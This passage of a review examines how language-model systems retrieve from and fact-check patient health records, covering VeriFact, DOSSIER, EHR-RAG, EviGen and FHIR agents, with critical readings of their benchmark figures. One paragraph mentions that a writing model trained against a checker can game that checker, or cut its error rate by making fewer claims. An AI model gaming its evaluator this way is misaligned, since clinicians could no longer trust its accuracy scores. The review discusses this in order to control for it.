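| Search once, favouring recent records | 59.2 | 54.5 | 4,089 |
| Summarise it week by week | 57.9 | 51.7 | 61,968 |
| Agent | 64.2 | 62.1 | 35,786 |

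A single search did about as well as reading everything and used about a seventh of the tokens. It probably missed some evidence but made up for this by removing distractions. Favouring recent records seemed to worsen answers to questions about events over time. Weekly summaries used the most tokens and did badly on those questions, since a detail that one summary leaves out is no longer available to the next.

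The agent's advantage of 4.6 points is well outside the margin of error. But the same three models averaged 75.1% when given only the key evidence, so the agent recovered about 30% of the accuracy they lost when they had to find that evidence in the full history. The agent also used slightly more tokens than the models did when they read the full history directly.

### Retrieval by date and by risk factor

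Standard retrieval looks for passages that resemble the query, but a passage can be important without resembling it. One alternative is to take account of when an event happened. Cao, Chen and Guo (2026), in *EHR-RAG*, did this in a system that predicts outcomes from long records made up mainly of structured data. They reasoned that recent events often matter most, but that the beginning of a record may show how a disease started. For diagnoses, procedures and other text entries, their program calculates

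*score* = α × *similarity* + (1 − α) × *time*

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two parts. The time part is

*time* = max(e^(−*r*/*R*), e^(−*s*/*S*))

Here *r* is the time from the event to the moment of prediction, and *s* is the time from the start of the record to the event. The constants *R* and *S* control how quickly the two weights fade. The resulting curve is U-shaped, high at both ends of the record and low in the middle.

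This could work against the invented patient with the warfarin error. Suppose the letter about her bleed is 170 days old, the mistaken June note is 80 days old and *R* is 90 days. The letter's time score is e^(−170/90), or about 0.15, and the June note's is about 0.41. Her record began in 2024, so neither entry gets much weight for being early. Unless the letter matches the query much better, the program will rank the June note above it.

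Models may neglect the middle of a record even without such weighting. They often use information near the beginning or end of a long input more reliably than information in between, a problem called "lost in the middle". In *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), the success rate with full records was 6.7% for instructions that depended on the middle of the record. The test was small, and the confidence interval ran from 0% to 17%.

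EHR-RAG handles numbers separately because embedding models are poor at distinguishing numerical values. It groups results by test, chooses the tests relevant to the question and supplies the latest values of each. This would help with the invented patient's eGFR of 28, since the model would receive it together with her earlier values. The system also repeats its search until the model classifies the evidence as sufficient, and it searches separately for evidence for and against the predicted outcome.

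Cao and colleagues tested EHR-RAG with GPT-5 on four prediction tasks. They measured performance with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the possible outcomes so that rare ones count as much as common ones. EHR-RAG beat the best of five other methods on each task, by 3.6 points for long hospital stays, 11.3 for readmission within 30 days, 16.5 for heart attacks and 11.7 for anaemia. On three of the four tasks, ordinary RAG did worse than supplying the most recent events.

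The time weighting was not the main source of the improvement. Removing the special handling of dates and numbers lowered the score by 1.7 points for long stays and 4.0 for anaemia, while removing the search for evidence on both sides lowered it by 2.6 and 5.5. The paper also prints identical results for Claude Opus 4.5 and the far weaker Llama-3.1-8B, presumably by mistake, so it is unclear how well the gains carry over to other models.

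*EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a system to learn from past patients which evidence predicts death within a year, autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In one example, the system retrieved a note describing a boy as an "ex-32 weeker", meaning he was born at 32 weeks. The phrase doesn't resemble a question about ADHD, but very premature birth is a risk factor for it.

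EviGen works in four steps.

1. An embedding model turns passages from the notes and the descriptions of diagnosis codes into vectors.
2. The program compares these with a set of query vectors. Nobody writes these queries in words. Training adjusts them so that the passages they retrieve help to predict which patients had the outcome.
3. For each new patient, the program switches on only the queries that fit that patient's overall record. It retrieves the closest passages, makes a prediction and calculates how much each passage contributed to it.
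4. A language model receives the passages that contributed most and writes an explanation that quotes them.

Li and colleagues evaluated predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome receives a higher risk score than one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. EviGen scored 0.871 for death, 0.730 for autism and 0.704 for ADHD. The best results from four language models without special training, using either full records or ordinary RAG, were 0.831, 0.691 and 0.615 respectively.

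The comparison was uneven because EviGen had been trained on labelled patients and those models had not. A fairer test used Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same patients. Given up to 32,000 tokens of each record, it beat EviGen at predicting death (0.881) but did worse on autism (0.663) and ADHD (0.560). The records for autism and ADHD averaged more than 100,000 tokens, so the Llama model was not shown most of their text. The records for predicting death averaged about 14,000 tokens.

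The clearest evidence for the retrieval method comes from a test that held the number of passages fixed. EviGen's predictor had an AUC for death of 0.661 when given only the five passages most similar to ordinary queries about risk factors, and 0.868 when given the five that EviGen ranked highest. The same change improved the four language models by 13.8 to 21.4 percentage points, so the passages EviGen picked were also useful to other models.

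Li and colleagues note that the method needs enough patients with known outcomes, which is a problem for rare diseases. The method is also designed for prediction. A version trained to predict bleeding might well find the invented patient's earlier bleed, but that training would not specifically lead it to check whether she still takes warfarin.

### Results with stronger models

Most of the models in these experiments were older or smaller than today's strongest. GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024, and *ObGynLongBench* tested the cheaper versions of commercial models. Two other studies from 2026 used more capable models, although stronger ones have since come out.

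Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient. The records came from 68 Stanford patients with a median of 400 notes each. A model generated the questions and reference answers, and physicians checked them. The main measure was fact recall, the share of facts in the reference answer that the tested model's answer included.

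Claude Opus 4.7 achieved the highest recall, 0.78, when given as many recent notes as its context window could hold, but it still left out more than a fifth of the expected facts. The models made few false statements, and in a sample of 50 answers, the record supported 99.2% of the facts stated. The recall scores may overstate the omissions, because a good answer can include different facts from the reference answer. When Cahoon and colleagues scored answers to 87 questions against the most favourable of several valid reference answers, recall rose by 0.12 on average.

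Both kinds of loss still occurred with these models. GPT-5.4 could not find the note on the treatment plan at the onset of a patient's atrial fibrillation because the note was too old to fit in the window. Claude Opus 4.7 had the report of another patient's latest bone marrow biopsy in its input but contradicted itself about whether the biopsy existed. When a program retrieved the most relevant documents instead, Claude found the report, which showed normal bone marrow function.

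Overall, retrieval by meaning achieved recall equal to or higher than long inputs while processing 69% fewer tokens. Its advantage was clearest for weaker models and old evidence. When a question required a fact from more than 180,000 tokens back, recall fell by 0.16 if the model was given recent notes but did not fall significantly with retrieval. Questions that combined evidence from several encounters remained harder with every method.

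An agent did not help, unlike in *ObGynLongBench*. Claude Opus 4.7's recall was 0.08 lower with the agent than with recent notes, possibly because this agent could search only by keyword. A search for "bleed" will not find a note that says "GI haemorrhage", however many related questions the agent tries with the same word.

In *ClinSeekAgent*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave their agent better tools, including searches by date and value and direct database queries. They tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,800 questions from MIMIC-IV that asked for predictions such as a patient's next diagnosis or drug. The models received a selection of events from the past 24 hours, the full record, or tools to search it. If the full record exceeded 100,000 tokens, the program removed the oldest entries. The table gives F1 scores.

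| Input | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Selected events from the past 24 hours | 61.7 | 57.8 |
| Full record, up to 100,000 tokens | 62.6 | 59.6 |
| One round of searches | 58.5 | 57.6 |
| Repeated searches | 63.9 | 59.3 |

Claude Opus 5 did best with repeated searching, while GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well with repeated searching and the full record. The differences were small but grew with record length. On records of more than 250,000 tokens, repeated searching beat the shortened full record by 2.1 points for Claude and 1.3 for GPT. The models were predicting what doctors did next, so the scores don't directly measure how often a model finds a fact already in the record.

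One of Wu and colleagues' examples is close to the warfarin case. The first search showed that a patient had been taking an anticoagulant and had a CT scan on order. The agent then searched for the scan report, found a large brain bleed and correctly predicted a drug to reverse the anticoagulant. When the model was limited to one round of searches, it had to write all its queries before getting any results. It never retrieved the report and predicted the anticoagulant, which the bleed had made dangerous.

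An agent could find the invented patient's letter in the same way, even if the letter ranked 75th in the first search, but it would need a clue, such as a mention of the bleed or the other hospital. If the first search returned only the medication list and the June note, which both record that she takes warfarin, the agent might have no reason to search again.

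## VeriFact: checking each statement against clinical notes

A search that runs before the model writes relies on a guess about what the text will need. VeriFact, which Chung and colleagues built at Stanford, searches the record after the text is written, using each statement as a query. It searches only the clinical notes, so it can check a laboratory value only if somebody mentioned the value in a note. The next section covers systems that check claims against the record's tables.

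### From text to verdict

One open model, Llama 3.1 70B, splits the text and judges the claims.

1. The program cuts the text into pieces of at most 128 tokens, breaking where the subject changes. The model rewrites each piece as a list of atomic claims.
2. The program and the model process the patient's notes in the same way. The resulting statements are the "facts" that VeriFact checks against, and the program stores each one with its date, the type of note and the type of author.
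3. For each claim, the program runs two searches over the facts. One compares vectors, as in ordinary RAG. The other looks for shared words, which can help with drug names and abbreviations.
4. A reranker, a model that reads the claim and a fact together, scores the combined results again. This is usually more accurate than comparing two vectors made separately, but too slow to run on every fact in the record. The program keeps the best facts, up to 50.
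5. The judge receives the claim and these facts. It decides whether the facts address the claim at all and, if they do, whether they fully support it. It then gives one of the three verdicts and a short reason.
6. The program reports the percentage of claims with each verdict and summarises the reasons.

The judge's instructions tell it to treat the facts as correct. They do not say what to do when two facts conflict.

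The intubation error mentioned earlier shows how this works. The generated summary read, "Due to worsening septic shock, the patient required vasopressors and was intubated." Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, and intubation means putting a breathing tube into the windpipe. The model split the sentence into two claims, that worsening septic shock was the reason for the vasopressors and that it was the reason for the intubation.

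For the second claim, the judge received 23 facts. In several, nurses had written that the patient was intubated for a procedure, returned to intensive care with the tube in place and had it taken out shortly afterwards. The judge labelled the claim Not Supported, with the explanation that a different reason appeared in the notes. The claim about vasopressors passed, as did 26 of the other 28 claims in the summary. If VeriFact had checked the sentence as a whole, the correct claim about vasopressors would have failed too.

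Even this verdict took some interpretation, because nothing in the quoted notes ruled out shock as a factor. A patient in shock may need a breathing tube for a procedure that a healthier patient could have under sedation.

The example also shows a weakness in the search. Two of the retrieved facts differed only in using "procedure" or "procedures". The program removes only exact duplicates, so near-copies can fill many of the 50 places when a record contains a lot of copied text.

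### Errors in splitting

Splitting a sentence into separate claims helps because a sentence can be partly right. The prompt for this step gives the example of a sentence saying that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1968 for discovering the photoelectric effect. The model should produce two claims, one about the reason for the prize, which is roughly right, and one about the year, which is wrong.

Splitting also turns doctors' shorthand into checkable statements. In summaries written by doctors, 19.8% of the sentences had no clear truth value because they were fragments, instructions, questions or too vague. Only 0.4% of the atomic claims from the same summaries had this problem.

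But the model can make mistakes when it splits a list. One summary said that a chest X-ray, an ECG, CT scans and an echocardiogram had shown no sign of an acute heart or lung problem, endocarditis or orbital cellulitis. A doctor would understand that each test ruled out the conditions it could detect. The model instead produced the claim that the echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart, showed no orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye. Four kinds of test and three findings make 12 possible pairs, and several of them are equally absurd. A checker may reject such a claim even though the original sentence was reasonable.

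Splitting the notes can also introduce errors into the evidence. The model is prompted to extract hypotheses as well as established facts. In one patient's record, it extracted from a senior doctor's note that the patient's confusion was "likely related to infection", and from a junior doctor's note that it "was from infection". If the junior doctor also only suspected an infection, the model has turned a suspicion into a certainty, and the judge will treat it as true.

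### The test against clinicians

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on the Brief Hospital Course, the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay, for 100 patients from MIMIC-III. Each patient had two versions, the doctor's original and one that Llama 3.1 70B wrote from that admission's notes. The researchers split both versions into sentences and, separately, into atomic claims, which gave 13,290 statements in all.

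Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement. They could search the same notes as VeriFact, and they did not know whether a doctor or a model had written the text. The work took 1,618 hours, or roughly two and a half minutes per label. The majority verdict became the reference label. For 478 statements, all three clinicians gave different verdicts, and additional clinicians settled those.

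The table compares how often two clinicians agreed with how often VeriFact, at its best setting, agreed with the reference labels.

| Text | Unit checked | Agreement between clinicians (%) | VeriFact's agreement with reference labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | Sentences | 84.7 | 92.7 |
| Model-written | Atomic claims | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Doctor-written | Sentences | 66.6 | 66.8 |
| Doctor-written | Atomic claims | 73.3 | 64.9 |

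On model-written text, VeriFact's lead over the clinicians is 8.0 percentage points when both are scored on sentences and 0.3 when both are scored on atomic claims. The abstract suggests that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task, but it compares VeriFact's 92.7% for sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% for atomic claims.

Even that comparison favours VeriFact, because it is easier to agree with a majority than with another individual. When three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. If three-way splits are ignored, the published figures imply that a typical clinician matched the reference label for about 92% of the sentences and 94% of the atomic claims in model-written text. This slightly overstates the clinicians' agreement, since each of them helped to set the majority. By this estimate,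 VeriFact matched the reference labels about as often as a clinician did for sentences, and less often for atomic claims.

The final version appeared in *NEJM AI* as *Verifying Facts in Patient Care Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (2026). The best agreement rose to 93.2%, again compared with 88.5% between clinicians. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the accompanying dataset, which has 13,070 statements instead of 13,290 and includes verdicts from nine judge models. The largest of these models have 70 billion parameters, and none is close to the strongest models of late 2026. The more detailed results below come from the preprint.

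### What a judge that always answers "Supported" would score

High agreement can be misleading when nearly all the claims are Supported. If 94 of 100 claims are Supported, a judge that always answers "Supported" will agree with the reference labels 94% of the time but find none of the six that aren't. Sensitivity is the share of claims with a given reference label that the judge labels correctly. For this judge, it is 100% for Supported and 0% for both Not Supported and Not Addressed.

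The real share of Supported claims in the model-written summaries was probably close to that. It can be estimated from Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and that Chung and colleagues also report. When the two negative verdicts are merged into one,

AC1 = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), with *e* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

where *a* is the plain agreement, *e* is the agreement expected by chance and *p* is the share of Supported verdicts, averaged over VeriFact's labels and the reference labels. For atomic claims at the best setting, *a* is 0.893 and AC1 is 0.88. Solving for the other two gives an *e* of about 0.11 and a *p* of about 0.94.

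The published figures are rounded and *p* averages two sets of labels, so the share of "Supported" in the reference labels alone is less certain. It lies between 87% and 96% for atomic claims and between 90% and 97% for sentences. A judge that always answered "Supported" would score within these ranges. VeriFact's scores of 88.8% and 92.7% also fall within them, so they do not show that it is good at finding errors.

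The same figures imply that VeriFact's sensitivity for atomic claims in model-written text was at least about 90% for Supported. For the two negative verdicts combined, it was at most about 77% and may have been far lower. VeriFact and the clinicians agreed in rejecting at most 3% of all claims and disagreed on 10.7%. In one of its best settings, VeriFact labeled no model-written sentences Not Addressed, so its sensitivity for that verdict was zero.

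VeriFact's results on doctor-written summaries are better evidence that it can tell the verdicts apart, because far fewer of the claims in those summaries were Supported. A judge that always answered "Supported" would have scored at most about 75% on atomic claims, while VeriFact scored 79.2% with the negative verdicts merged.

### Clinicians disagree about negative verdicts

The reference labels are least reliable for the claims that matter most, those the notes may not support. When at least one clinician had chosen Supported, agreement between clinicians ranged from 66% to 89%, depending on who wrote the text and how it was split into statements. When at least one had chosen a negative verdict, agreement was only 31% to 51%.

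Selection explains part of the drop, because the statements that at least one clinician labelled Not Supported include every case where the other two did not. A two-to-one split counts as 33% agreement, since one pair in three agrees. But agreement on these 3,402 statements was only 31% to 34%, so few of the verdicts can have been unanimous. Allowing for three-way splits, all three clinicians chose Not Supported for fewer than one in ten of the statements.

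Some of these disagreements must come from one clinician finding a note that another missed. Others probably come from the definitions, since a clinician could reasonably label a partly supported claim Not Addressed if the notes leave out the important part. So when VeriFact disagrees with a negative reference label, it is not always clear that VeriFact is wrong.

### More evidence and more Supported verdicts

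The number of facts given to the judge mattered more than any other setting that Chung and colleagues varied. The table shows agreement with the reference labels when the program used the reranker, searched the whole record and listed the facts by date.

| Facts retrieved | Model-written, atomic claims (%) | Model-written, sentences (%) | Doctor-written, atomic claims (%) | Doctor-written, sentences (%) |
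|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.9 | 70.4 | 53.9 | 59.4 |
| 10 | 77.3 | 83.5 | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| 25 | 85.3 | 91.6 | 63.2 | 65.0 |
| 50 | 88.8 | 92.1 | 64.9 | 64.4 |

Most verdicts stayed the same however many facts the judge received. Those that changed usually moved towards the reference label. If the judge receives only five facts, a claim can fail because the note that supports it ranked sixth, and the judge cannot distinguish this from a claim with no support anywhere in the record.

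The researchers' hardware limited them to 50 facts, and they concluded that more would probably help. That seems right for atomic claims, but for sentences, agreement had almost levelled off by 25 facts, and for doctor-written sentences it fell slightly at 50. Each test used facts in the same form as the statements. A sentence contains about 2.2 times as much information as an atomic claim, so 25 sentences give the judge roughly as much evidence as 55 atomic facts.

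According to a blog summary, the final version of *Verifying Facts in Patient Care Documents Generated by Large Language Models* found that 100 sentences worked best and that smaller judges got worse when given too many facts. It also found that whole sentences from the notes were better evidence than atomic facts, possibly because splitting separates a treatment from its reason or date. These second-hand results fit the problems with splitting described above.

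Searching the whole record also worked better than searching only the current admission. With 50 facts and the other settings unchanged, it raised agreement from 83.6% to 88.8% for atomic claims in model-written text and from 90.0% to 92.1% for sentences. The improvement is a little surprising because the model wrote its summaries from the current admission's notes alone. The earlier notes may describe the patient's medical history more fully.

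With more evidence, VeriFact returns more Supported verdicts. Since most claims in model-written text are Supported, its agreement with clinicians can rise even while it misses more errors. The AC1 figures suggest that this happened. With five facts from a plain vector search of one admission, about 4% of the atomic claims were rejected by both VeriFact and the clinicians, compared with at most 3% at the best setting. The five-fact version was still worse overall, because it raised many more false alarms and disagreed with the clinicians on 38% of claims. But a hospital that chooses its settings by agreement alone may end up with a checker that lets more errors through.

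### True statements without a source

Agreement was much lower on the doctors' own summaries, largely because the doctors had sources that are missing from MIMIC-III. A doctor might correctly write that a patient improved on the ward after leaving intensive care, but neither VeriFact nor the clinicians checking the summary would find this in the notes. The model had only the MIMIC-III notes, so it could not draw such statements from the record.

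The correct verdict for such a statement is Not Addressed, but VeriFact too often returned Not Supported. Merging the two negative verdicts raised its agreement with the clinicians on doctor-written text by 10 to 15 percentage points, so a large part of the disagreement was about which negative verdict to give.

A doctor would respond differently to the two verdicts. Not Supported suggests an error in the draft that needs correcting, while a Not Addressed claim may be an invention or new information that the doctor wants to record. If VeriFact labels new information Not Supported, the verdict wrongly implies that the notes contradict it, when they only omit it. The reason printed beside the verdict may make this clear if the doctor reads it.

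Chung and colleagues expect the same problem when a doctor edits a model's draft. The model can only repeat or distort what is in the notes, while the doctor may add something that a patient or colleague said. These additions are often the most valuable part of the edit, but they are also the statements VeriFact is most likely to reject. The problem is worse for patients who are new to a hospital, since almost everything their doctors write will lack a source until their old records arrive.

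These results do not measure how often VeriFact rejects true statements, because nobody checked the statements against the hospital's complete records.

### Dates and order

A judge can only detect that a fact is out of date if it takes into account when the fact was written. Chung and colleagues tried three ways of presenting the same facts. The first listed them by relevance, without dates. The second listed them chronologically with the date and hour of each note, and the third replaced the date and hour with the time before discharge, such as "4 days 15 hours ago". No format was consistently best, and the researchers concluded that the judge seemed insensitive to order and time.

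In their tables, however, the formats made almost no difference for sentences in model-written text. For atomic claims, the best agreement was 88.8% with dates and 86.0% with the relevance order, a gap that is probably too large to be chance. An atomic fact such as "The patient was intubated" doesn't include a time, so the date adds more to it than to a full sentence, which may already mention the timing.

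Individual verdicts can also change even when the averages differ little. One claim was that a patient's confusion came from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. The search returned seven facts, including a nurse's note that he had taken Ambien instead of methadone the previous afternoon and two notes in which doctors attributed the confusion to an infection. The judge chose Not Supported and cited the infection when the facts were sorted by relevance, but chose Supported and cited the nurse's note when the same facts were sorted by time.

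The second verdict is wrong on the evidence given. The nurse recorded what the patient took but did not call it the cause, and the doctors had another explanation. The nurse's note came last in the time-ordered lists, and the judge may have given too much weight to its position.

Adding dates to the facts may therefore not be enough for the invented patient with the warfarin error. The judge would still have to identify the June note as copied text, and VeriFact's instructions do not include this step.

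### Later tests

Stanford has since adapted the method to monitor ChatEHR, a model that works on live records and is covered below. Other researchers have used the VeriFact dataset to train checkers and tested them on more patients.

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, trained a small medical model, Med42-8B, on the clinicians' labels and tested it on the records of patients it had not trained on. Of the claims it most confidently labelled Not Supported, only 29% were flagged correctly. This was better than guessing, since only about 8% of all the claims were Not Supported, but a doctor using the tool would have found that most flags were false alarms. The flags also missed 82% of the claims that clinicians had labelled Not Supported.

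Liu and colleagues also describe the labels differently than the dataset's creators do. They use Not Supported only for claims that the evidence contradicts, and Not Addressed for claims with insufficient evidence. Under the original guidelines, partially supported claims are also Not Supported. Rates of Not Supported claims from different studies may therefore not measure the same thing.

Although the checker's single verdicts were unreliable, the researchers could use it to compare whole summaries. Llama-3.1-8B wrote eight summaries from each selection of a patient's notes, and the checker counted the problems in each. The researchers then trained the writing model to prefer the better of two summaries with a similar number of claims. They matched the number of claims because a model can otherwise lower its error rate just by making fewer of them.

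On 20 patients held back for testing, the share of claims labelled Not Supported fell from 10.7% to 1.9% when measured by the checker used in training, and from 11.6% to 6.4% when measured by GPT-4o. The GPT-4o result is more believable because the writing model had been trained to satisfy the first checker. Two researchers who compared summaries without knowing which model had written them also preferred the trained model for accuracy, by 56 judgements to 18, with 26 ties or other answers.

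The same study then used data from 1,000 patients in MIMIC-IV. Both judges assessed the same 10,042 claims from the untrained model. The small checker labelled 1.94% of them Not Supported, and GPT-4o labelled 11.17%. The share of summaries with at least one such claim was 17.8% according to the small checker and 58.5% according to GPT-4o. No clinician labelled these claims, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

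The two judges did agree that training lowered the rate by about one percentage point. Automatic verdicts may therefore be more useful for comparing two models than for estimating how many errors either makes. MIMIC-IV also comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III, so this did not test how well the checker works on another hospital's notes.

Haredasht, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, tested language models as judges on a different task. Clinicians first listed the key facts that a discharge summary should contain, and several models then voted on whether each fact was there. This method can reveal omissions, which VeriFact does not detect.

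The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, so a judge giving the same answer every time would score zero. The models' majority vote scored 81% against an expert panel, compared with 67% for a single expert. But checking a short summary for a listed fact is much easier than searching a whole record for evidence, and the method works only if clinicians have written the list.

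## Checking by database query, record graph and quoted sentence

VeriFact's verdicts depend on how a model interprets up to 50 statements from the notes, and reordering those statements can change a verdict. Some designs leave the model less to interpret. A program can query the patient's database tables and derive the verdict from the result, link the entries in a record into a graph before a model judges a sentence, or build an answer from sentences quoted from the notes. These methods show a doctor more clearly where a verdict or answer came from, but they still depend on what the record contains and whether the search finds it.

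### Turning a claim into a query

*DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that checks claims against a patient's tables of vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and admission diagnoses. A language model turns each claim into a database query but never receives the tables, so a hospital can use a commercial model without sending it the record. The model still receives the claim, which may reveal something about the patient.

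One of their examples is the claim that a patient received a vasodilator, a drug that widens blood vessels. The patient's table lists nitroprusside, which is a vasodilator, but doesn't contain the word "vasodilator". The system checks this claim in four steps.

1. Two tagging programs find the medical terms in the claim and look up their codes in the Unified Medical Language System, a vocabulary that gives all the names of a concept one code. "Blood thinners" and "anticoagulants", for instance, share a code.
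2. The language model receives the claim, the codes and the column headings of the tables. It writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, and specifies how many matching rows would make the claim true or false.
3. The program runs the query on a database that contains the patient's tables and a general knowledge base. The knowledge base holds 7.3 million relations between medical concepts, drawn from the abstracts of published papers. One relation is that nitroprusside is a vasodilator, so the query returns the row for the patient's nitroprusside.
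4. The program counts the rows and gives a verdict of True, False or Not Enough Information. These correspond roughly to Supported, Not Supported and Not Addressed. The rows serve as the evidence.

In the last step, the result depends on the number of rows the query returns, *n*, and on the lower limit *l*, upper limit *u* and verdict *p* that the model has set. If *n* is 0, the result is Not Enough Information. If *n* is at least 1, the result is *p* when *n* lies between *l* and *u*, and the opposite of *p* when it doesn't. The table applies this rule to three claims.

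| Claim | Rule set by the model | No rows | One row | Two rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient received a vasodilator | True if there is at least 1 row | Not Enough Information | True | True |
| The patient received a vasodilator at least twice | True if there are at least 2 rows | Not Enough Information | False | True |
| The patient did not receive a vasodilator | False if there is at least 1 row | Not Enough Information | False | False |

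The rule allows for missing records when a query returns no rows, but not when it returns one. If only one dose is recorded, the system marks a claim that the patient received the drug "at least twice" as False, although staff could fail to record a second dose as easily as a first. The system can refute, but never confirm, a claim that a patient did not receive a drug.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 4,250 claims about 100 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III. They generated the claims from 20 templates and wrote queries by hand to produce the answer key. For comparison, they gave each claim and the patient's data directly to small open models that a hospital could run itself.

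| Method | Model | Correct verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DOSSIER | Claude 2 | 78.6 |
| DOSSIER | CodeLlama 13B | 65.8 |
| Older query-writing system | T5 | 54.6 |
| Reading the data directly | MedAlpaca 7B | 46.7 |
| Reading the data directly | Asclepius 13B | 39.3 |
| Reading the data directly | Llama 2 7B | 32.8 |
| Reading the data directly | ClinicalCamel 13B | 32.5 |

The correct verdict for half of the claims was Not Enough Information, so always giving that verdict would have scored about 50%, more than any model that read the data directly. Claude 2 was also much stronger than the models it was compared with, and nobody tested it on reading the tables directly. CodeLlama's result is better evidence that queries help, because CodeLlama is about the same size as the models that read the data.

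A doctor can also check a verdict by inspecting the rows. The researchers checked 100 claims that DOSSIER had correctly judged True or False, and the rows supported every verdict. But template claims are easier to turn into queries than a doctor's own sentences. When Claude 2 reworded 500 of them, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.8%. Some of the claims also made no clinical sense, such as one about giving a vasodilator to a patient whose blood pressure was already dangerously low.

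### What an empty result means

An empty result may mean that the event never happened, that nobody recorded it, or that the query searched for the wrong thing. DOSSIER returns Not Enough Information in all three cases, and also when the query fails to run or the model doesn't write one. Zhang and colleagues intend this verdict to prompt the doctor to check by hand. That is safer than treating an empty result as proof that nothing happened, but the doctor can't tell from the verdict which explanation applies.

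Failed searches were common on the hardest claims, which required the knowledge base and two of the patient's tables. DOSSIER was right about 97.6% of the claims for which the correct verdict was Not Enough Information, but only 50.8% of the others. These figures imply that about 29% of its Not Enough Information verdicts were wrong, because the tables contained the answer. The 97.6% also overstates how well DOSSIER recognizes missing evidence, since a broken query leads to the same verdict.

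Many of the errors came from matching terms to codes. In one case, the tagging programs labeled "a penicillin-containing product" as a penicillin allergy. In another, the patient's table had the code for normal saline, but the model used the code for sodium chloride solution. The knowledge base did not connect the two codes, so a query with the model's code would not find the saline.

An empty result is also stronger evidence in some tables than in others. Hospital staff record each dose they give, so if the table of administered drugs shows no vasodilator during a stay, the patient probably did not receive one. A list of medicines taken at home is much less complete. For the invented patient with the warfarin error, a query for warfarin would find the 2024 entry on her medication list and return True. A query for a stop order at her own hospital would find nothing, because doctors elsewhere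 had stopped the drug.

Unlike VeriFact, a query could check a claim about her eGFR of 28 directly against the laboratory table.

### Agents that search FHIR records

Newer systems let an agent write its own searches and try again if they fail. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents on 2,931 questions about individual MIMIC-IV patients, whose records were in FHIR format. The questions came from an earlier collection based on what hospital staff want to know. The correct result was empty for about 24% of them. The average patient had about 9,000 FHIR resources, or 3 million tokens of text, so no model could read a whole record.

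The best agent used OpenAI's o4-mini and could search repeatedly and write code to filter and count what it found. It answered 50% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% without the code. The table shows its results by the type of resource that a question required. Recall is the share of the necessary resources that the agent retrieved.

| Resource needed | Recall (%) | Correct answers (%) |
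|---|---|---|
| Conditions (diagnoses) | 100 | 100 |
| Procedures | 99 | 81 |
| Encounters (visits and stays) | 98 | 79 |
| Observations (measurements and test results) | 64 | 37 |
| Medications and medication orders | 20 | 14 |
| None, because the correct result is empty | – | 74 |

Excluding the questions with an empty result lowers the agent's accuracy to about 43%. As with DOSSIER, an agent that searches badly can still get those questions right.

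Three of the errors Lee and colleagues describe show how an agent can report that something is absent when it is in the record.

- Asked how often staff had measured a patient's ostomy output (waste collected through a surgical opening), the agent answered 0. The correct answer was 68. It had searched the procedures, but the measurements were among the observations.
- Asked when a patient's respiratory rate was first below 23 that day, an agent reported that no such observation existed. It had searched with the code for respiratory rate in LOINC, an international standard for tests and measurements. The hospital's data used a local code instead.
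- Asked how often doctors had prescribed famotidine, a stomach medicine, during a patient's last stay, the agent answered 0 instead of 1. It had retrieved the right orders, but they did not contain the drug's name. Each order pointed to a separate resource with the name in it, and the agent did not follow the link.

The respiratory-rate example also shows that systems can share a format such as FHIR and still use different codes. A second, broader search would probably have caught this error and the one about ostomy output. If an agent finds no respiratory rate under one code, it can fetch all of that day's observations and look at their names. The famotidine error needed a different fix, since the orders were already there.

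These agents used models from 2025, and stronger ones would probably avoid some of the mistakes. Still, the low recall for medications shows that an agent could miss relevant records when answering questions like the one in the warfarin case. An agent that reports "no stop order found" should at least show which resources and codes it searched, so that a doctor can judge how far to trust the answer.

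### A graph of each patient's record

A query works best when a claim corresponds to particular rows in a table. Some errors can be found only by reading several parts of a record together. For example, a statement that a patient takes a drug may conflict with an allergy, an order to stop the drug or an abnormal laboratory result, each possibly in a different table. Ye, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *CuraView* that ordinary retrieval often misses such connections, and they built a graph of each patient's record to recover them.

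A language model extracts entries of nine types from the record: the patient, diagnoses, drugs, laboratory tests, laboratory results, vital signs, symptoms, procedures and hospital departments. It labels the links between them, such as "prescribed" between a patient and a drug or "result of" between a value and a test. To check a sentence in a discharge summary, the program finds the 20 entries closest to it in meaning and adds the entries directly linked to them, along with summaries of related clusters. A model then reads this evidence and gives the sentence one of four grades.

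- E1 means that the record explicitly supports the sentence.
- E2 means that the support is indirect. Long-term use of metformin, for example, suggests that a patient has diabetes.
- E3 means that the record offers no support and the sentence looks suspicious.
- E4 means that the record contradicts the sentence.

CuraView therefore still relies on a model judge, but gives it evidence with explicit connections. The design covers less than the argument for it does, because allergies and stop orders have no entry type of their own and the graph has no link for stopping a drug.

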